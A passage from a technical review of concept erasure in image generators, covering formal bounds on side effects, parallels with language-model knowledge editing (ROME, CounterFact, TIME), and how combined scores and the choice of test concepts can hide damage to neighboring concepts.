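Leaving out mares, ponies, stallions and foals reduces the overlap, and with it the conflict, but both remain for different animals that look alike. Donkeys alone cover 41% of the horse activations, so $\kappa$ for donkeys, zebras and mules together is between 0.41 and 0.81. Subtypes also can't explain STEREO's heavy damage to the neighbors of "cat", since most of them are wild cats.

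Wang and colleagues acknowledge some limits, including that they tested only objects and, on SDXL, only three targets with one method. They provide good evidence that the more aggressive methods do more harm where representations overlap, but the theorem doesn't show that every possible method must do so.

### A tradeoff between information and fidelity

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also argue that some loss is unavoidable, but they start from information theory. Let $C$ be 1 if the prompt contains the target and 0 otherwise, and let $X$ be the picture. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ measures how much the picture reveals about $C$, and they regard an erasure as perfect when it is zero. They claim that for any method

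$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}}+\alpha\,I(C;X)\;\ge\;\beta$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}}$ is the average FID between the edited and the original model's pictures for prompts without the target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unspecified positive constants that depend on the model's capacity. Their argument, which they give only as a sketch, is that a model of limited capacity has to change weights that other prompts also use.

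If $C$ records whether the prompt names the target, a small variation on the word check from the beginning contradicts this. The program replaces any prompt containing "horse" with a random prompt that doesn't contain it. The pictures then carry no information about $C$, and all other prompts produce the same pictures as before, so both terms are zero. Nothing in the sketch rules out a network of ordinary size doing the same. The definition of perfect erasure is also too weak, because a model that drew a horse for every prompt would have zero mutual information as well.

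A second result in the same paper comes closer to the claim about $\kappa$. Fu and colleagues state that the fidelity loss is at least $f(\mathcal{E})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the target's entanglement with other concepts and $f$ is some increasing function. They don't specify $f$, so the result gives no number that an experiment could test. They define $\mathcal{E}$ as the mutual information between $C$ and pictures from prompts that don't mention the target. Taken literally, this definition would make every concept's entanglement zero, because $C$ is always 0 for such prompts.

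### Upper limits on the damage

Other formal results aim to show that side effects can be small. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, assumes that the network's noise predictions change smoothly with its weights, with a constant that is again called $L$ but has nothing to do with activations. For a prompt $q$ without the target or any related word, the claim is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid q)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(x\mid q)\big)\;\le\;L\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2$$

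The left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of pictures changes, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights. A small edit therefore has small side effects. Carter leaves out the neighbors by excluding related words, although the smoothness assumption applies to donkeys as much as to cactuses. The inequality doesn't explain why neighbors are damaged more, and it doesn't guarantee that an edit this small would erase anything.

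Carter also shows that erasure is complete if the target's word vector produces the same keys and values as a neutral word in every layer, because the model then behaves exactly as if the prompt contained the neutral word. This assumes that the target's meaning sits only in its own vector, but the test by Lu and colleagues, in which a puppy appeared even without the vector for "puppy", suggests otherwise. Another result is that edits affecting only the late denoising steps leave the early ones unchanged. Such an edit preserves the layout of a donkey picture, but it can't undo anything about a horse that the network determines early. An edit that began after step 25 would also cause no displacement at the point where Wang and colleagues measure it.

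Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, limit the damage during training. Their method is for generators such as Z-Image, which process text and image as one sequence with shared weights. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasure loss and the preservation loss, and let $\tau$ be a tolerance. Each training step moves the weights against the direction

$$g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-g_e\cdot g_p-\tau}{\|g_p\|^2}\right)$$

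If erasing conflicts with preserving by no more than the tolerance, $\lambda$ is zero and the method only erases. Otherwise, it adds just enough of $g_p$ to keep the rise in preservation loss at each step within $\tau$ times the learning rate $\alpha$. After $t$ steps, the total rise is at most on the order of $t\tau\alpha$. The main experiments use 1,000 steps and set both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ to 0.001, so this product is 0.001.

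The bound assumes steps small enough for the losses to behave almost linearly. To save computation, the implementation also estimates $\lambda$ from recent changes in the preservation loss instead of calculating it exactly. Most importantly, that loss covers only the empty prompt and a list of concepts chosen in advance, so a concept left off the list, such as "donkey", has no guaranteed protection.

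Jiang and colleagues also claim that training converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the weights improves both losses at once. There can be many such points, ranging from a barely edited model to a badly damaged one, so convergence to one doesn't establish how much a given level of erasure reduces preservation. In their tests, a smaller tolerance preserved more and erased less.

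## Parallels with knowledge editing, and what a single score hides

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model without retraining the model. Researchers in this field face much the same problem as developers who erase concepts, and they defined measures for it earlier. A fact has a subject $s$ (the Eiffel Tower), a relation $r$ ("is in") and an object $o$ (Paris). The edit replaces $o$ with a new object $o^*$, such as Rome. The new fact must hold however it is worded, and unrelated facts must stay the same.

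### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method, ROME, and a test set of 21,919 records, CounterFact. The facts to insert in CounterFact are false, because a language model may already assign a high probability to a true one, which would make the edit too easy.

Let $p$ be the prompt used for the edit, $p'$ a paraphrase of it, and $p_n$ a prompt about a neighbor, which here means another subject for which the old object is correct. With $P$ for the edited model's probabilities, the three scores are

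$$\text{Efficacy}=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{P(o^*\mid p)>P(o\mid p)\}$$

$$\text{Paraphrase success}=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{P(o^*\mid p')>P(o\mid p')\}$$

$$\text{Neighborhood success}=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{P(o\mid p_n)>P(o^*\mid p_n)\}$$

Each is the share of prompts for which the inequality holds. The names come from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, a method for making many such edits at once. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reverses the last inequality, presumably a misprint, since the reversed version would reward an edit for changing the neighbors too.

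*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) explains the scores with an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The probabilities below are invented.

| Prompt | Correct after the edit | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Rome | 0.90 | 0.02 | Pass |
| "The location of the Eiffel Tower is" | Rome | 0.30 | 0.25 | Pass |
| "The Louvre is in" | Paris | 0.35 | 0.40 | Pass |
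| "Notre-Dame is in" | Paris | 0.45 | 0.30 | Fail |

Efficacy and paraphrase success are both 100%, and neighborhood success is 50%. The Louvre passes even though Rome is now almost as probable as Paris, because the scores count only which city is more probable. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average lead. When they edited the language model GPT-2 XL with ROME, the new object was more probable for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases, but its average lead was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts and only 62.7 on the paraphrases.

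The neighbors in CounterFact don't have to resemble the subject. In a record reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), the edit changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. The philosopher Leibniz counts as a neighbor because he also worked in Vienna.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 XL. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

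| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Neighborhood success | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning works for most paraphrases but also changes many neighbors. Limiting the size of the weight changes protects the neighbors but makes the edit fail on about half of the paraphrases. ROME avoids both failures, and its neighborhood success is 97% of the unedited model's.

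ROME changes a single weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store that returns a value for each key. They compute a key $k_*$ for the subject, search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object, and set

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

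$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

so a subject moves further the more its key resembles $k_*$, much as "donkey" lost a part of its vector when the three-dimensional edit removed "horse". ROME's neighborhood score suggests that the keys of different subjects usually lie far enough apart.

### How the measures reached image generators

In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) applied the aims of efficacy, generality and specificity to image generators. They credit these aims to research on language models and cite the MEMIT paper, which uses CounterFact's scores. Belinkov also co-wrote the ROME paper.

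Their method, TIME, changes what a generator assumes when the prompt leaves something open. In one test, "a dog" should produce a green dog. Puppies and bulldogs should then turn green too, while cats and wolves should not. TIME finds new key and value matrices by minimizing

$$\sum_i\|W'c_i-v_i^*\|_2^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|_F^2$$

where $c_i$ is the vector of a word in "a dog" and $v_i^*$ is the key or value that the same word has in "a green dog". The setting $\lambda$ determines how strongly the edit keeps to the old weights.

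For a single text vector $c$ of length one, the solution shifts the output for any other vector $x$ by

$$(v^*-Wc)\,\frac{c\cdot x}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, which Orgad and colleagues use, "dog" moves 91% of the way to its new value. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the shifts for dogs, puppies and wolves by the same factor, so it makes the edit weaker but no more selective. The published examples fit this. When an edit puts cows on a beach, a low $\lambda$ also puts goats there. A high $\lambda$ leaves goats unchanged, but the edit no longer works for paintings of cows.

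On 104 such edits, TIME reached 88.1% efficacy and 69.0% generality, compared with 10.5% and 12.3% for the unedited model. Specificity fell from 90.1% to 68.3%, but FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. Even the first image-editing test of this kind showed that a general quality score can miss damage to neighboring concepts.

Gandikota and colleagues present TIME's matrix edit as background to UCE. Lu and colleagues then made the three aims the criteria for concept erasure in the MACE paper. They cite ROME, MEMIT and TIME as earlier work on editing matrices, but name no source for the aims. They probably took the aims from this line of work, since the terms are the same.

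The definition of specificity changed between knowledge editing and concept erasure. CounterFact tests subjects that share the edited fact's old object, and TIME tests concepts close in meaning to the edited one. Lu and colleagues define specificity as preserving concepts that are "semantically unrelated" to the target, which leaves out the most demanding part of the original test, although some of the CIFAR-10 classes they test are close to each other. EraseBench and similar benchmarks later included closely related concepts again.

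Researchers still use the original three scores for language models. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how well edits survive later training on other tasks. They made 100 edits to Llama 2, then fine-tuned it using small added matrices. After fine-tuning, efficacy fell from 86.0% to 76.3% for MEMIT and from 93.3% to 58.0% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that later training can freely overwrite that space. SPEED uses the same principle for image generators, so researchers should test whether its erasures are equally fragile.

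### When the neighbors are too easy

Before CounterFact, a common test called zsRE paired each edit with one random, unrelated fact. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those facts only slightly, from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbors, it lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues conclude that random facts detect damage poorly because an edit mostly spreads to related subjects. Everyday captions have the same weakness in tests of concept erasure.

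CounterFact can also be too easy, because it tests each neighbor in isolation. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* puts the edited fact before the prompt about the neighbor, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". CounterFact+, a stricter version of the dataset, does the same. The first sentence activates the edit just before the model completes the second. But even an unedited model may copy "Rome" from the first sentence, so the edited model's score should be compared with the unedited model's score on the same prompts.

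An equivalent test for images would put target and neighbor in one prompt, such as "a horse and a donkey in a field", and check that the horse disappears while the donkey stays. Saha and colleagues ran a test that comes close, in which erasing a wooden bench left behind a wooden bird, but most benchmarks test neighbors one at a time.

Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, looked for damage even closer to the edit. They used questions with several correct answers and added one more, such as China to the countries that have hosted the Winter Olympics. The usual tests check whether the model still places Big Ben in London. Ma and colleagues also check whether France and the United States are still on the list. They measure forgetting with

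$$\mathrm{AFF}=1-(1-\mathrm{RFF})\cdot\min(1,\mathrm{CPC})$$

RFF is the weighted share of old answers that, after the edit, are less probable than the most probable wrong answer. CPC is the average probability of the old answers after the edit divided by their average before it. If RFF is 0.1 and CPC is 0.5, forgetting is $1-(1-0.1)\times0.5=0.55$.

A second score, built in the same way, measures how much wrong answers gain. Ma and colleagues found that existing methods insert the new answer well but seriously disrupt the old ones. Their answer lists need checking, because the wrong answers in their published Olympic example include Japan and Russia, which have both hosted the Winter Games.

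The same idea applies to parent classes in image generators. After a developer erases "horse", a prompt for a farm animal should still produce cows, pigs and sheep in roughly the same proportions as before.

### Neighbors that ought to change

If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy, while its height and the name of its engineer stay the same. Researchers call such changes ripple effects. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, therefore keep two lists for every edit, one of facts that should change with it and one of facts that should not:

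$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\text{facts correctly updated}}{\text{facts that should change}},\qquad \mathrm{NRR}=\frac{\text{previously correct facts now wrong}}{\text{facts that should stay}}$$

They applied five editing methods to the language model GPT-J on RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects. On average, the edited models updated 62.5% of the first list and lost 64.7% of the second. The true loss rate may be higher, because the formula's denominator includes facts that the model got wrong before the edit.

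The five methods don't show a simple tradeoff. GLAME had the best result on both lists, with 68.2% of facts updated and 54.5% lost. AlphaEdit updated almost as many, 66.8%, but lost the most, 71.2%.

Huang and colleagues also found more damage where the preserved facts had keys close to the edited one, or lay close together. They treat this as a correlation, but the geometry of a linear edit gives a reason for it. If the edit must leave a preserved fact exactly as it was, and the size of the weight change has a fixed limit, the largest possible change to the edited fact shrinks by a factor of

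$$\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

where $d$ is the cosine between the two keys. This is the same result as in the earlier example of protecting a close neighbor of "horse".

Edits to image generators have ripple effects too. When Orgad and colleagues edited a generator to draw more software developers as women, it also drew more CEOs as women, and they call it debatable whether that is desirable. When the erased concept is a horse, a single picture can contain items from both lists, since the jockey should stay when the horse goes.

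### Where the comparison fails

Unlike an edited fact, which has a correct new answer, an erased concept has no prescribed replacement. Lu and colleagues require only that the picture look natural and show either something generic, such as the sky, or the target's parent class. When they erased celebrities, they counted how many pictures still showed a face. The two versions of ESD produced fewer faces, so a prompt for an erased actor often didn't produce a person. An efficacy score counts all of these pictures as successes. Developers could avoid this by naming the replacement in advance and testing for it, as TIME does with the green dog.

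Facts also have logical consequences. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it follows that the tower is in Italy, so two people writing a test would agree on the answer. Erasing horses doesn't settle how a generator should draw a jockey, because it draws jockeys with horses only because the two often appear together in its training images.

The boundary between what should change and what should stay the same is also clearer for facts than for visual concepts. An edit about the Eiffel Tower should not affect the Louvre, however similar their keys are, and a program can find the neighboring subjects for CounterFact by looking up what else is in Paris. No database lookup can determine whether an image generator should still be able to draw a mare after "horse" is erased.

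Measurement is also simpler for language models, because researchers can read the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" directly. For image generators, they have to sample pictures and label them with an imperfect classifier. A difference of one or two points therefore means less for image generators, especially when the edited model's pictures are harder to classify.

### Combining the scores

Both fields often reduce the results to one number. For efficacy $E$, generality $G$ and specificity $S$, the harmonic mean is

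$$H=\frac{3}{\frac1E+\frac1G+\frac1S}$$

Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean to combine their three scores. Lu and colleagues also use it for objects, where $E$ is one minus the classifier's accuracy on images prompted with the target's name, and $G$ is one minus its accuracy on images prompted with synonyms. They don't test synonyms for celebrities, so that formula has only two terms.

The harmonic mean falls sharply if any one of the scores is low. The eraser that returns a blank image for every prompt has an ordinary average of 66.7 but a harmonic mean of zero. MEND scores 14.9 in the CounterFact table, lower than the unedited model.

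However, a middling score doesn't show what went wrong. Fine-tuning and constrained fine-tuning score 65.1 and 66.9 on CounterFact but fail in opposite ways. A clearer example comes from Lu and colleagues, who erased 100 celebrities with two reduced versions of MACE. One version still drew 67.8% of the erased faces recognizably and kept 85.1% of the others, while the second drew only 0.1% of the erased faces but kept just 32.2% of the others. Their harmonic means are nevertheless close, at 46.7 and 48.7.

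For artists' styles, Lu and colleagues instead calculate their score by subtracting the CLIP score for 100 erased artists from the CLIP score for 100 artists to be preserved.

| Method | Erased artists | Preserved artists | Difference | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 14.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 | 14.1 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 | 17.1 |
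| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 | 77.7 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 | 12.7 |

The difference measures how well an edit separates the two groups of artists, but it leaves out any change common to both. Ablating Concepts changed almost nothing and ESD-u lowered both groups' scores by about ten points, yet their differences are only 0.6 apart. UCE has the second-best difference in the table, but its FID shows that erasing 100 artists ruined its everyday pictures.

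### How the test concepts decide the ranking

A combined score also depends on which concepts are used to measure specificity. This can be checked with the figures from Wang and colleagues. In the table below, $E$ is unlearning accuracy, $G$ is 100 minus the indirect recovery rate, and $S$ is the preservation of either controls or neighbors. The ranks cover the eleven methods with a published leakage figure.

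| Method | Harmonic mean with controls | Rank | Harmonic mean with neighbors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 96.6 | 1 | 78.5 | 7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.1 | 2 | 85.4 | 2 |
| SLD | 95.8 | 3 | 80.9 | 3 |
| UCE | 89.2 | 6 | 86.0 | 1 |
| STEREO | 86.6 | 7 | 39.4 | 11 |

For the same edited models, RECE beats UCE by more than seven points when the test uses controls such as cactuses, but loses by more than seven when it uses neighbors of the target such as donkeys. If the preservation score combines both, UCE wins as long as controls make up less than about 42% of it, so a test designer could decide the outcome without noticing. STEREO scores 86.6 on controls, above ESD's 84.9, even though STEREO destroys most of the target's neighbors.

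UCE's narrow lead over AdvUnlearn in the neighbor column doesn't mean much, because UCE's results vary so widely between targets. Averaging across targets before taking the harmonic mean also favors uneven methods, because a good result on one target can offset a failure on another. Lu and colleagues instead calculate the score for each class and then average, which gives UCE 85.5 on the CIFAR-10 classes. Averaging first would give 86.4.

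### What one score and two axes are good for

A single score is useful when a program has to choose among hundreds of settings, but only if someone has fixed the test concepts and their weights beforehand. The weights need as much thought as the concepts. Two of the three terms in the harmonic mean measure how well the target is removed, and only one measures how well everything else is preserved. That balance might suit a developer blocking abusive images but not one removing a single cartoon dog.

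When comparing published methods, it is better to report specificity and generality separately than to combine them into one score. Wang and colleagues recommend this, with neighbors chosen by how much their activations overlap with the target's. Readers can then discard any method that another beats on both axes, without having to agree on weights, and can see whether a weak method fails to erase the target or damages its neighbors.

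A developer still has to pick one method. MACE combines the two aims during training with fixed weights. Jiang and colleagues object to fixed weights and instead erase as much as possible within a set tolerance for damage. The same approach works for choosing between finished models. Among the eleven methods, a developer who can accept at most 5% leakage would choose SLD, or RECE if the edit has to be in the model's weights. One who needs to preserve at least 80% of the neighbors would choose UCE and accept more leakage.
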